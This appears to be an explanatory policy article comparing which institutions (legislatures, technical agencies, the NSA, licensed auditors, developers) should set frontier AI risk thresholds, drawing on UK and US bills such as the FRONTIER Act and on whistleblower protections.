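The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The government repeated the promise in vaguer terms that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the law would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. By mid-2025 the government had postponed the bill to a later session.

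The government does not appear to have introduced a frontier AI bill since, and Andy Burnham's response to AISI's warnings in November 2026 still relied on developers' cooperation.

Kyle's plan would have solved two of AISI's problems by stopping developers from refusing to give it models and by reducing ministers' control over it. The plan would not by itself have settled how much capability is too much, so Parliament would have had to write a threshold, give AISI the power to set one, or leave the decision to developers.

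### Who should decide?

The proposals would give the power to five kinds of institution, in different combinations.

| | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Limited; relies on outside advice | Open to lobbying | Months to years | Public votes and elections |
| Technical agency | Potentially high, with enough money | Good from developers, weaker from ministers | Weeks to months | Ministers, courts and published findings |
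| Security agency | Very high on hacking, uneven elsewhere | Good from developers, weak from the president | Fast | Mostly hidden from the public |
| Licensed private auditors | Varies; few experienced firms | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Fast once inside a company | Loss of licence; little liability under the FRONTIER Act |
| Developers | Best knowledge of their own models | None from their commercial interest | Days | Public criticism, and penalties where a law applies |

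AI models can go from failing a cyber range to completing it in a month, which is too fast for legislatures to follow. The number of deaths that justifies delaying a product changes more slowly, so a legislature can reasonably decide which harms count and how much risk the public should accept, and leave the technical test to someone else.

A technical agency could write that test and revise it in public. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go furthest in this direction. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the bill would set up a testing programme under the Energy Department and bar commercial release of a model until it meets the safety criteria.

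The best argument against relying on such an agency is that CAISI lost two directors and stopped publishing within a few months. A statute could protect a director from sudden dismissal and require regular publication. The draft Great American AI Act would provide the statute and the money, but it would let the Commerce Secretary choose the director.

The NSA knows more about attacks on computer systems than any other candidate, and it can use classified information that no private auditor may see. The need for secrecy justifies hiding its test from developers and attackers, but not from other experts with security clearances, who could catch mistakes in it.

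People disagree most about private auditors, partly because they draw opposite conclusions from the lack of testing methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, objects that severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that don't yet exist. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* agrees, but sees this as the reason to license auditors. It argues that a guaranteed market would draw money and talent into a field that now relies on a few small groups such as METR and Apollo Research.

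A market may well produce more tests, but they may not be strict if developers can choose the most lenient licensed firm. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The Under Secretary could reduce this risk by assigning auditors to developers, or by having a second auditor repeat some of the work. The FRONTIER Act allows a second auditor to do this but lets the developer choose the first one.

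Developers can act within days and know their models best, which is a good reason to have them test first but a weak reason to let them write the law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. He considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. Anthropic had said in the summer that the government should be able to block unsafe models, so even a company that asks for regulation may want weaker rules when it drafts the text.

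Insiders could provide a check on all five, but the FRONTIER Act lacks the June draft's protection for employees who report violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a breach. The bill lets members of the public report safety incidents confidentially, but a company can break the law without causing an incident. An engineer who told the Under Secretary that her employer had misled its auditor would have no protection under the bill.
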